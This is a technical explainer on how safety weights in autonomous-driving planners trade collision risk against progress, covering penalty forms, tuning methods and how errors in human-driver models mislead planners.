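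The length of a time step has a similar effect when the score adds some terms at every step but counts a collision only once. A 2018 reward in the survey by Knox and colleagues adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so the deduction cancels a sixth of a second of driving. With steps half as long, it would cancel a twelfth of a second. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety rewards that give a small bonus for every time step without a collision, so their total also depends on the number of steps.

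The weight is even harder to interpret when terms overlap. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the score counts damage to the car twice, and neither weight alone gives the full penalty for a crash. The terms' labels can also be misleading. For example, an early reward for the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for a collision that causes complete damage, on the damage scale that Knox and colleagues report. It also deducts 2 when the car is fully in the wrong lane. Wrecking the car in the wrong lane therefore cancels the reward for about two metres of progress, and nearly all of that deduction is for being in the wrong lane.

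Safety terms can work against each other. A reward from 2020 has two: one deducts 50 points for a collision, and the other adds points for keeping a distance from other vehicles. Driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h on an empty road earns 225 points from the second term, more than four times the collision penalty, so a car that then crashes still finishes with about 175.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would make the exchange rate explicit. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars for 2020, a figure that government agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If a merge saves ten cents' worth of somebody's time, a planner using this price would accept an added probability of killing someone of at most one in 116 million. People can argue about whether that limit is right,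 which is hard to do with a bare weight of 1,000.

### When a weight acts like a constraint

A constraint sets no exchange rate between safety and task utility, because it excludes every plan that breaks it, however much utility the plan offers. In the merging scene, the planner waits if the collision probability is constrained to be zero, and it also waits at any weight above 200. A large enough weight can therefore lead to the same choice as a constraint, but whether it does so in general depends on the shape of the penalty.

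Suppose the planner has decided to merge and is choosing how large a gap to leave to the driver behind. If only progress mattered, the best gap would be 10 metres, and the task cost of a gap is its squared difference from 10. A safe gap is at least 20 metres. If the planner treats this minimum as a constraint, the best gap is 20 metres, at a task cost of 100.

The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable task cost would fall if the designer relaxed the requirement slightly. Here that rate is 2 × (20 − 10) = 20 units per metre.

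Now replace the constraint with a penalty on the shortfall below 20 metres. A linear penalty charges λ for each metre of shortfall, and a squared penalty charges λ times the shortfall squared. The planner minimises task cost plus penalty:

| Safety weight λ | Gap with a linear penalty | Gap with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 m | 15.00 m |
| 10 | 15 m | 19.09 m |
| 20 | 20 m | 19.52 m |
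| 100 | 20 m | 19.90 m |
| 1,000 | 20 m | 19.99 m |

With the linear penalty, the gap reaches 20 metres when the weight equals the multiplier, and raising the weight further does not change it. With the squared penalty, the shortfall is 10/(1 + λ) metres for a weight of λ, so it shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

The difference arises close to the limit, where a squared penalty adds almost nothing for a small violation, while the car still gains nearly 20 units per metre by closing the gap. The car therefore always does better by violating the limit slightly. A linear penalty grows at a constant rate, so once that rate exceeds 20 units per metre, the car cannot gain from any violation.

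Engineers call the linear version an exact penalty. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is a standard reference for its use in MPC. *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ₁ penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) restates the result that a squared penalty needs an infinite weight to recover the constrained solution, while a linear one needs only a finite weight above the largest Lagrange multiplier. The truck's safety term is squared, so even with a weight of 1,000, the truck should fall somewhat short of the full distance wherever keeping it would mean driving slower.

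Designers seldom know the threshold, because each constraint has its own multiplier at each step of the horizon and the multipliers change with the scene. If higher speed raises the required gap in the example from 20 to 30 metres, the multiplier doubles to 40. A weight of 20, which was just sufficient before, now leaves a gap of only 20 metres. According to Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, the safe rule is to set the weight above the largest multiplier across all starting states from which the planner can satisfy the constraints. They add that this bound is generally unknown in advance, so designers tune the weight instead. Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed a way to calculate a bound, but Wu and Braatz consider it complicated.

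The safety weight can also be too large. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) warns that beyond some size, the penalty dominates the objective so much that the optimiser can no longer numerically detect changes in the other terms. The planner would then meet the safety requirement but choose almost arbitrarily among the plans that meet it.

The theorem that Jerez and colleagues use also assumes a convex problem, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable plans is acceptable. Traffic often violates this assumption. A car can merge ahead of a driver or behind them, but a blend of the two plans would put it alongside them. So a weight can be high enough to enforce the required gap within one manoeuvre but too low to stop the planner from switching to another that breaks the requirement. For choices between separate manoeuvres, the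 threshold is the ratio from the start of this section, the gain in task utility divided by the added danger.

For an exact penalty to match the constraint, some plan must also satisfy the constraint. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot backed into a corner with an obstacle moving towards it, so that it cannot both stay inside its workspace and avoid the obstacle. With strict constraints, the optimisation problem has no solution, and the robot has no command to execute. With linear penalties, the planner always returns a plan, which depends on the weights. The robot stays inside and collides with the obstacle if the weight on the workspace boundary is larger, and crosses the boundary if the weight on the obstacle is larger.

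When the requirements are compatible, any exact-penalty weight above the threshold gives the same plan, so comparing two such weights, say 100 and 1,000, doesn't show which planner is safer. When the requirements conflict, the relative sizes of the weights determine which one the planner relaxes. Morton and colleagues describe the weight as a cap on the multiplier. The planner sacrifices at most that much of its other objectives for each unit of safety, whereas a strict constraint would make it sacrifice any amount.

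The form of the penalty affects how the planner distributes violations when requirements conflict. Linear penalties tend to confine violations to the requirements that clash, while squared penalties spread small violations over many requirements, including some that were never in conflict. Schwan, Lew and Plancher (2026), in *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections*, mention a third form that penalises only the largest violation. Under that rule, once a plan includes one pass two metres too close, further passes up to two metres too close do not increase the penalty.

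### Compromises that no weight selects

A designer can reach every sensible balance between progress and safety by tuning the weight only if the available plans trade one for the other in a particular way. Suppose the car in the original merging scene has a third option, which is to slow a little first and merge into the gap more gradually. This option is worth 7.5 units of task utility and has a collision probability of 0.01.

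| Plan | Task utility | Collision probability | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 200 | Score at λ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 10 | 0.02 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Merge gradually | 7.5 | 0.01 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The gradual merge is a reasonable compromise, and no other plan is both safer and more useful, but it never has the best score. It scores higher than merging ahead only when the weight is above 250, and higher than waiting only when the weight is below 150. As the weight rises past 200, the planner switches directly from merging ahead, the riskiest plan, to waiting, the safest.

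On a graph of task utility against collision probability, each weight sets the slope of a straight line. The best plan for that weight is the first one the line touches as it moves in from the side of high utility and low risk. The gradual merge lies in a dent in the trade-off curve between merging ahead and waiting, so no line touches it first and no weight selects it. If the gradual merge were worth 8.5 units, the curve would bulge outwards there, and any weight between 150 and 250 would select it.

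*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the usual reference for this weakness. In lecture notes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, de Weck and Willcox add that more finely spaced weights do not help, and that evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced solutions even where the weighted sum can reach them. A designer who tries ten weights and sees only two kinds of driving may conclude that nothing lies in between, when the search method is at fault.

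Replacing the safety weight with a constraint can let the planner choose the plan that weighting misses. If the planner maximises task utility subject to a collision probability of at most 0.01, it rejects merging ahead and chooses the gradual merge over waiting. The documentation for *Optimization Toolbox*, a software package for engineers, recommends optimising one objective and turning the others into limits when the trade-off curve is non-convex.

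Skipping the gradual merge is correct if the designer wants every collision to carry the same fixed penalty. A car that tossed a coin between merging ahead and waiting would average 8 units of task utility, compared with 7.5 for the gradual merge, at the same collision probability of 0.01. But a regulator or a passenger may care about the risk in each encounter, and half of the coin-tossing car's encounters carry a risk of 0.02. A fixed penalty per collision cannot express a limit of 0.01 on the risk of every merge.

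Changing the danger measure can also lead the planner to choose the gradual merge. If the safety term uses the square of the collision probability, the penalty for merging ahead is four times the penalty for merging gradually, instead of twice. The planner then chooses the gradual merge at any weight between about 8,300 and 15,000. At 10,000, the gradual merge scores 6.5 and the other two plans each score 6. However, the weight is no longer a fixed penalty per collision, because each additional percentage point of risk lowers the score by more than the one before.

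## How do designers choose the weight?

The effect of a safety weight depends on the other terms in the score, so a designer cannot look up the right value. Designers usually run the planner, judge how it drives and adjust the score until they accept the driving. Methods differ mainly in the standard they use to judge the driving, which may be intuition, a collision count, recordings of human drivers or a passenger's preferences.

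### Tuning by hand

Engineers usually tune the weights by trial before deployment and then leave them fixed, according to *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026). The designer runs the planner through a set of scenes, raising the safety weight if the car cuts in too closely and lowering it if the car hesitates at every gap, and stops when the driving looks right.

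Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, call their planner's weights heuristic and leave systematic tuning to future work. The planner takes a path from a driving network and refines it by minimising a cost with nine weights. Progress has a weight of 1. Closeness to other vehicles has a weight of 1.6 in an outer zone around each vehicle and 25 in a tighter inner zone.

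Hu and colleagues tested how much the exact values matter by scaling six of the weights one at a time, from half to one and a half times the chosen value. They then checked how often the planner would still have picked the same candidate plan in 41,858 planning cycles. Halving the progress weight left the choice unchanged in 69% of cycles, and halving the weight on following the network's path left it unchanged in 79%. For the other four weights, the choice was unchanged in more than 90% of cycles at every scale tested. They conclude that no weight has a narrow operating range.

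That test counts changed plans, not collisions. Progress contributed most to the cost in 94% of the cycles in which the car was moving, so the safety terms seldom affected the plan much. A badly wrong safety weight could change the plan in only one cycle in fifty and still cause most of the crashes.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that imitates how people react when a crash is imminent. The model chooses actions using a score that covers speed, comfort, lane position and collisions. The researchers set 13 parameters by hand, usually after trying three or four values of each, until the model's reactions resembled those of human drivers in two kinds of emergency, the only situations tested. Slight changes to the collision penalty made the model much less accurate, but most of the other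 preferences could vary with no clear effect.

With the same settings, the model also matched people fairly well in a third emergency, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Hand-tuned settings can therefore work in new scenes, although Schumann and colleagues consider hand-tuning impractical at scale. But their collision cost would be a poor choice for an automated car, because they fitted it to people who often crashed. In the hardest version of one emergency, most participants hit the oncoming vehicle, and the model hit it in 82% of its runs.

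### Sweeping the weight

In a sweep, the designer runs the planner in the same scenes at a series of weights, keeping everything else fixed, and plots collisions against progress. The designer can then pick, for example, the lowest weight that meets a collision target.

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a range of weights on predicted conflicts. In their simulator, every driver minimises a weighted cost while anticipating what the others will do. To create 93 tight conflicts, they took 12 pairs of vehicles recorded in Washington, D.C., and shifted one vehicle of each pair in time so that both would reach the crossing point within two seconds of each other.

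| Conflict weight | Runs with a collision | Median smallest gap | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 m (overlap) | 2.54 m/s² |
| 31.6 | 47% | −0.01 m (overlap) | 2.60 m/s² |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.51 m/s² |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 m | 2.29 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.86 m/s² |

Raising the safety weight from 10 to 100 barely changed the collision rate, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 cut collisions by nearly three quarters. A designer who stopped at 100 might have concluded that the weight hardly mattered. Braking also became gentler at high weights because the cars adjusted earlier.

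The remaining collisions came from a separate penalty for contact. That penalty had an upper limit, and close to contact the cars scored better by accepting it than by braking. A stiffer contact penalty eliminated all the collisions. Both cars in each conflict used the same conflict weight, so the sweep doesn't show how much one cautious car would achieve among less cautious drivers.

Collisions do not always fall steadily as a planner becomes more cautious. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) sweeps a safety parameter that increases the distance the planner effectively keeps from others. The collision rate rose and fell at small values, and generally declined only beyond 0.04. At the final setting of 0.094, which corresponds to a distance of 1.88 metres, the planner completed 100 runs without a collision, whereas 67 runs ended in one when the parameter was zero. An existing planner that used the same distance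 also had no collisions, so the collision count alone could not distinguish the two, but its average task cost was 9.95 instead of 7.29.

If designers plotted only collisions, a car that hardly moves would also look good. When Hu and colleagues removed the progress term from their cost function, collisions on 36 simulated routes fell from ten to two, but completed routes fell from 22 to 15. They point out that a stalled car may never reach the place where a conflict would have happened.

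### Fitting the weight to human driving

Designers can also fit the weights to recorded human driving. They start a simulated driver from a recorded position, compare its path with the one the person took, and adjust the weights until the two are close. Khakpour and colleagues did this for 819 recorded vehicles, with ten parameters for each, and reached an average position error of 1.00 metre.

They then checked which weights the recordings determine by setting each one to nine values across its range. Varying the weight on speed or acceleration typically changed the error by one or two metres. Varying the conflict weight from 10 to 1,000 typically changed it by 0.00 metres when the simulation was given where and when each trip ended, and by 0.06 metres when it was not. The recordings therefore fit almost any conflict weight in the range over which collisions fell from 48% to 12%.

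The formula for the conflict term explains why. For a predicted separation of s metres, the term is proportional to

exp(−s² / (2 · 3²))

In the recordings, the median predicted separation was between 9 and 13 metres. At 9 metres the term is about 1% of its maximum, and at 13 metres it is less than 0.01%. Drivers who stay this far apart reveal almost nothing about how much speed or comfort they would give up to avoid a close pass. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when the recordings contain few close encounters.

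Khakpour and colleagues recommend fitting only the weights that the recordings determine, and setting the others from safety and comfort targets. When they raised the conflict weight to 1,000 and the steering weight to 100, this safer setting predicted new vehicles slightly better than the fitted one, with an error of 7.29 metres compared with 7.45.

### Learning from comparisons, with safety left out

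A passenger who cannot put a number on comfort can still say which of two rides was better. Preference learning assumes that the passenger picks ride a over ride b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(w · r_a) / [exp(w · r_a) + exp(w · r_b)]

where r_a and r_b list how well each ride did on each term of the score, and w is the list of weights. The program looks for weights that make the passenger's choices probable.

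Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, apply this to a car on a simulated three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. At each step of its ten-second horizon, the planner adds up

cost = 0.5 · (w_v · J_v + w_M · J_M + w_a · J_a) + 0.5 · J_TTC

J_v penalises driving below top speed, J_M penalises motion sickness and J_a penalises harsh acceleration. The program learns the weights w on these three terms, which add up to one. The safety term, J_TTC, has a fixed weight of 0.5. It is zero when the predicted time to collision is at least five seconds and rises to 1 as that time falls to zero.

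Mo and colleagues invented three passengers. Alice cares only about speed. Bob weighs speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey likes speed but reacts very badly once her sickness passes a threshold. They tested each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, which made nine scenarios. In each scenario the car drove 256 one-minute episodes. After every eight episodes, the program compared pairs of episodes, treated the one with the higher average emotion score as the passenger's choice, and updated the weights.

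| Passenger | Susceptibility | Speed weight | Sickness weight | Acceleration weight | Steps with a supervisor override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 2.292% |
| Alice | Medium | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.354% |
| Alice | High | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 4.271% |
| Bob | Low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 | 1.250% |
| Bob | Medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 1.146% |
| Bob | High | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 0.625% |
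| Zoey | Low | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 1.979% |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.823 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 1.875% |
| Zoey | High | 0.610 | 0.059 | 0.331 | 1.771% |

The learned weights raised the average emotion score in seven of the nine scenarios. One of the two failures, Zoey with high susceptibility, also matters for safety because she spent 7.75 seconds above her threshold in one of the four test rides, though she stayed below it in the other three. Her average score fell from 0.746 to −33.25. A weighted sum sets no hard limits, so it can work well for a passenger on most rides and still let her exceed her threshold on another.

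Mo and colleagues kept the safety weight fixed so that learning would change only the relative importance of the passenger's own objectives. This was sensible because, by her scores, Alice prefers the faster ride however close the car comes to other vehicles, so nothing in her choices would have kept a learned safety weight high. A passenger's choices also do not reflect the interests of people in other cars.

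Even with the safety weight fixed at 0.5, however, the trade-off between risk and speed can change. Under the equal weights that the program started from, one unit of J_TTC counted as much as three units of J_v. It counted as much as about one unit under Alice's learned weights, and 7.4 units under those for Bob with low susceptibility. The override rates are consistent with this, since Bob's three are the lowest. But each rate comes from only four rides, and Bob's weights on sickness and acceleration also discourage abrupt manoeuvres.

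The overrides come from a separate supervisor, a safety filter that checks each plan over the next 1.5 seconds. If it predicts that the car will leave the road or enter a protective zone around another vehicle, it tries a set of constant steering and acceleration commands. It picks the acceptable command that changes speed and heading least. If none is acceptable, it picks the one that delays the violation longest. The supervisor intervened in 1.621% of the learning frames, or about four of the 240 control steps in a one-minute ride.

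The full method had no collisions in 2,304 learning episodes and 1,188 evaluation episodes. A reduced version without the acceleration term had one in its 2,304 learning episodes. Because the supervisor was active throughout, these counts don't show whether a weight of 0.5 would be enough without it. The planner also predicted the other vehicles using the Intelligent Driver Model, the same model that controlled them, which made prediction unusually easy.

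The two backup systems, the supervisor's overrides and the planner's fallback for failed optimisations, together broke the car's motion limits on 106 control steps. Sideways acceleration reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s². Mo and colleagues want both systems to respect those limits before anyone tests the planner in a real car.

### Automated search

Bayesian optimisation automatically chooses which weights to try next. *PRISM* (2026) uses it for a two-armed robot. A statistical model uses the runs so far to estimate how any set of weights would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. The program picks the weights with the greatest expected improvement and runs a full episode with them. It adds up the cost of every step and a final cost that depends on whether the task succeeded, updates the statistical model, and repeats. At the end it returns the weights with the lowest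 observed cost. *Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes the same kind of search for automated cars among human drivers with different driving styles.

Such searches need few trials. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) reports a search of 32 experiments, with laps of several minutes each, in which the 31st gave the best result. Using few trials works well for path following, where every lap yields a measurable error, but it is a handicap for safety, because collisions are rare. If each episode carries a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 97% chance that 32 episodes will contain no collision. Unless the tuning objective also counts near misses, the program will then rank the weights on progress and comfort alone, and it may return a low safety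 weight because no collision happened to occur.

A designer who uses the search must still decide how heavily to penalise a collision, because the program needs a score for each episode that includes that penalty.

### A language model as tuner

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let a passenger adjust the planner in ordinary language. Their program sends a language model (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024) a plain description of six cost terms, some rules of thumb, the current weights, a description of the traffic situation and the passenger's request. The language model returns an interpretation of the request, a whole-number weight for each term, a target speed and a non-technical summary. The weights range from 0 to 10 in the prompt, but from 1 to 10 in the paper's description of the method. The passenger sees only the summary and must approve it before the new weights take effect.

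The program divides each whole number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by a nominal value the engineers tuned by hand. A second, much larger penalty applies whenever the predicted collision probability exceeds 5%, and the language model cannot change this penalty.

In a simulated merge, the weights changed in the directions the passenger asked for. For example, "I'm feeling dizzy" raised the weights on smooth steering and acceleration. The driving changed much less, because the surrounding traffic set the pace. Across all requests, the average speed stayed between 3.1 and 3.5 metres per second and the merge took 10.0 to 10.4 seconds.

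Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also generated two sets of weights for a harder merge, in which a driver did not cooperate. The first set came from a description that put safety before progress, and the second from one that began after the merge and included the sentence "No immediate collision risk is present." When they used the second set from the start, the car crashed. They attribute the crash to that sentence, which led the language model to give collision risk too little priority.

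The weight on collision risk had dropped only from 150 to 100, but the speed weight had risen from about 1.2 to 3.1, so the weight on risk relative to speed had fallen by nearly three quarters. The large fixed penalty did not prevent the crash either, because it depends on the predicted collision probability and so offers no protection from a driver whom the human model wrongly expects to make room. Switching from the cautious weights to the assertive ones after the merge avoided the crash, but safety then depends on the person or program that decides when the merge is over.

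### Rare collisions and simulated people

Most of these methods rely on collision counts somewhere, and collisions are rare. Suppose one weight leads to a collision in 1 of every 1,000 merges and another in 2 of every 1,000. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the designer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

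trials of each weight, where p₁ and p₂ are the two collision rates. This comes to about 23,500 trials each, or 47,000 in total. With only 1,000 trials each, the more dangerous weight has an 18% chance of producing fewer collisions than the safer one and a 21% chance of producing the same number.

A run of trials without any collision is also weak evidence. After n such trials, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 3/n, so the 100 collision-free runs in *DR2-MPPI* rule out only rates above 3%. Mo and colleagues ran 3,492 episodes without a collision, covering roughly 3,800 kilometres. Even if all the episodes are independent, that result is compatible with about one collision every 1,300 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated a lower rate for drunk teenage drivers, one collision every 2,000 kilometres.

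Designers can learn more from each run by making collisions more likely. In the tight conflicts that Khakpour and colleagues built, the collision rate was 43% at a weight of 100 and 12% at a weight of 1,000, and about 30 independent runs at each weight would be enough to tell such rates apart. But the recordings contain hardly any conflicts like these, so designers have little to check the simulated drivers' reactions against.

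Simulation also makes it practical to run 47,000 trials, but these trials measure collisions with simulated people. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) compares planners by how often the car crosses ahead of a human driver and how often a collision results. It draws the driver's decisions from the same model the planner uses, to test the planner with a correct human model. The improved planners crossed first more often and kept collisions below the chosen limit of 5%. That limit holds for real drivers only to the extent that they behave like the model.

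If real drivers fail to yield twice as often as simulated ones, a weight that produces 1 collision per 1,000 merges in the simulator will produce about 2 per 1,000 on the road. A difference of this size takes 47,000 trials to detect, and running more simulations does not reduce it. Tuning can make the error larger, because it favours weights that score well because of the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, a low safety weight lets the planner make more progress without more collisions in the simulator.

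Tuning on one human model and testing on another can reveal such errors. Hu and colleagues did something close to this. They chose weights with one driving network, then used them with the forecasts of two others, on 11 routes each. Compared with letting each network drive alone, collisions fell from 17 to 9 with one network and from 20 to 5 with the other. With the second network, the car also completed less of its routes, 71% instead of 85%. The simulated traffic was the same throughout, so the test varied the forecasts but not the behaviour being forecast.

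Carroll and colleagues varied the people in their recommender study, and the learned user model overrated only the recommender that had no penalty. If the same holds for driving, the simulator will overrate planners with low safety weights the most, and a designer who tunes for progress will tend to choose one of them.

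## Why can a heavy safety weight fail when the human model is wrong?

The safety weight multiplies the danger that the human model predicts, which may differ from the real danger. In the merge example, merging ahead is worth 10 units of task utility, waiting is worth 6, and the safety weight is 1,000. The true collision probability of merging ahead is still 0.02. If the human model predicts 0.001 instead, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so merging ahead scores 9 and the planner merges ahead. With the correct probability, merging ahead would have scored −10 and the planner would have waited.

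The underestimate has the same effect as a lower weight. If p is the true collision probability and p̂ the predicted one, the planner in effect weights the real risk by

λ_effective = λ · p̂ / p

which here is 1,000 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 50, low enough to accept a collision probability of up to 8% for the same gain.

A higher weight stops this merge only if it exceeds 4/0.001 = 4,000. A weight that high also blocks merges for which the model correctly predicts a risk of 0.001, although these score 9 at the designer's intended weight and are worth making. If the model underestimated every risk twentyfold, the designer could restore the intended trade-off by multiplying the weight by 20. But real errors differ in size and direction, so no single weight can correct them all. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, consider simulated drivers that follow rules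 like the Intelligent Driver Model too accommodating. Simulated drivers that replay recorded paths seem too aggressive, because they never deviate for anyone.

If the predicted risk is zero, the penalty is zero too, and the planner merges at any finite weight.

### How the search finds the model's mistakes

Because a planner compares many candidate plans, underestimates of risk are more likely to affect its choice. Suppose it considers several ways of merging ahead, each worth 10 units and with a true collision probability of 0.02. The model's predictions are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.005. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. At a safety weight of 1,000, it merges if that prediction is below 0.004.

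| Candidates compared | Average of the lowest predicted risk | True risk | Chance that the planner merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.02 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.0123 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0038 | 0.02 | 50% |

Although the plans are equally dangerous and the model is unbiased, the plan chosen from 1,000 candidates looks about five times safer than it is. Real planners have fewer independent errors to select from, because similar plans tend to have similar errors.

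Raising the weight to 4,000 lowers the threshold to 0.001 and, with 1,000 candidates, cuts the chance of merging from 50% to 7%. In the merges that remain, the model underestimates the risk at least twentyfold, compared with at least fivefold at the lower weight.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this effect in business decisions. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In a 2007 correction, they revised some of the figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A planner is therefore most exposed when it compares many plans of similar merit, such as hundreds of variations on one manoeuvre.

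Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a version of this result for a driving planner. Let J(a) be the predicted score of plan a, J\*(a) its true score and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) the model's error. The planner chooses â, while the truly best plan is a\*. Since the planner chose â, we know that J(â) ≥ J(a\*). Writing each predicted score as the true score plus the error and rearranging gives

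J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*)

The left side is the true value lost by choosing the wrong plan. If the model is unbiased for every fixed plan, e(a\*) averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen plan is at least the average loss. In the merge example, the planner predicts 9 for a plan worth −10, an overestimate of 19. It correctly predicts 6 for waiting, so choosing the other plan loses 16.

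When the predicted collision probability p̂ differs from the true probability p, the error in a plan's safety penalty is λ · (p − p̂), where λ is the safety weight. A heavier weight therefore magnifies the model's mistakes along with the penalty. The planner then ranks plans more by their predicted risks, which helps only if those predictions are good.

Qu and colleagues' planner scores 135 candidate plans in each of two rounds, ten times a second, so it has many opportunities to select one whose collision risk is underestimated. They set its safety weight to 50 so that the penalty for a collision predicted with certainty from the first step would roughly equal the total reward of a good plan. The penalty for a predicted collision probability of 0.02 throughout the horizon is only 1.

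### Plans that lead outside the training data

The errors in that table were equally large for every plan. A learned model's errors are usually larger for behaviour that is rare in its training data, and Qu and colleagues argue that the planner's search tends towards such behaviour. A planner can improve on the recorded driving only by trying something different, such as braking later or pulling out earlier than competent drivers do, and recordings of competent drivers rarely show what happens after that.

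*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the situations a model learned from and those it has to make predictions about. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives an example in which engineers fit a model to helicopter flights near a desired path, then use it to design a controller. The controller takes the helicopter into states that those flights did not cover, where the model may be poor. A merging planner could do the same with a human model fitted to gaps of 15 metres or more. If the model predicts the same gentle braking when the car cuts in 5 metres ahead, the tighter merge will look safe and may score better.

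Errors can also accumulate within a single forecast, because many human models predict one short step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. After one mistake, the model is predicting from a situation that never arose. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on this effect that originated in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010):

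J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The bound concerns a program π that imitates an expert π\*. Here, the expert is the person and the imitator is the human model. J is the total expected cost over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. The extra cost is O(εT²), so it grows at most in proportion to the error rate and the square of the number of steps.

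*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the imitator's expected total loss. If the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the probability that its first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this loss by the probability and summing over all T steps gives at most about T²ε.

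For a four-second forecast in steps of a tenth of a second, T is 40. With an error rate of 1%, the model would make 0.4 mistakes on average if each step started from the correct situation, whereas the bound allows 16. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives 6.4 mistakes over 40 steps and about 20 over 80, so doubling the horizon roughly triples the number of mistakes.

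The bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the error rate is equally low in the situations the imitator creates. Many small errors in traffic are recoverable. For example, a driver going slightly too fast can slow down. Growth can also be faster than quadratic. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as 2^T even when the imitator's training error is within a standard limit. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) recovers a quadratic bound, but only by assuming that the controlled system is stable in a certain sense.

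A more basic limitation is that ε comes from recordings of people responding to other human drivers, and a planner may propose an action that none of those drivers tried. The error rate can then exceed ε from the first step, and the bound no longer applies.

More data of the same kind may not solve this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained programs to imitate experts that had information the imitators lacked, using simulated robots such as a humanoid and a dog. Errors grew strongly with the horizon, whereas earlier work on similar tasks found little growth when the imitator could in principle copy the expert exactly. This suggests that errors grow mainly because the imitator cannot represent the expert's behaviour, and less because it has too few examples. Human models for driving probably have the same limitation, because a car's sensors seldom reveal whether a driver is tired or in a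 hurry.

Replanning limits how much forecast error accumulates, because each planning cycle starts a new forecast from measured positions. But the decision to begin a merge depends on the later seconds of the forecast, where the accumulated error is largest.

### Seeing a merge and making one

Even a model that predicts recorded traffic very well can mislead a planner about the effects of the planner's own actions. Suppose there are 100 recorded encounters between a merging driver and a driver in the target lane. The driver in the target lane slows down in 60 of them and holds speed in the other 40. The merging drivers watch for this, so they pull in ahead in 57 of the 60 and in only three of the 40.

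The driver eased off in 57 of the 60 recorded merges. A network that learns to predict the driver's behaviour from the merging car's path will therefore predict a 95% chance of easing off for any plan to merge ahead. Now suppose an automated car merges ahead whatever the driver is doing. If drivers decide before the merge whether to ease off, only 60% will do so. If half of the merges in front of a driver who holds speed end in a collision, the true collision probability is 0.2, but the network's forecast implies 0.025. With a safety weight of 100, the planner scores the merge at 7.5 and chooses it over waiting, although its true score is −10.

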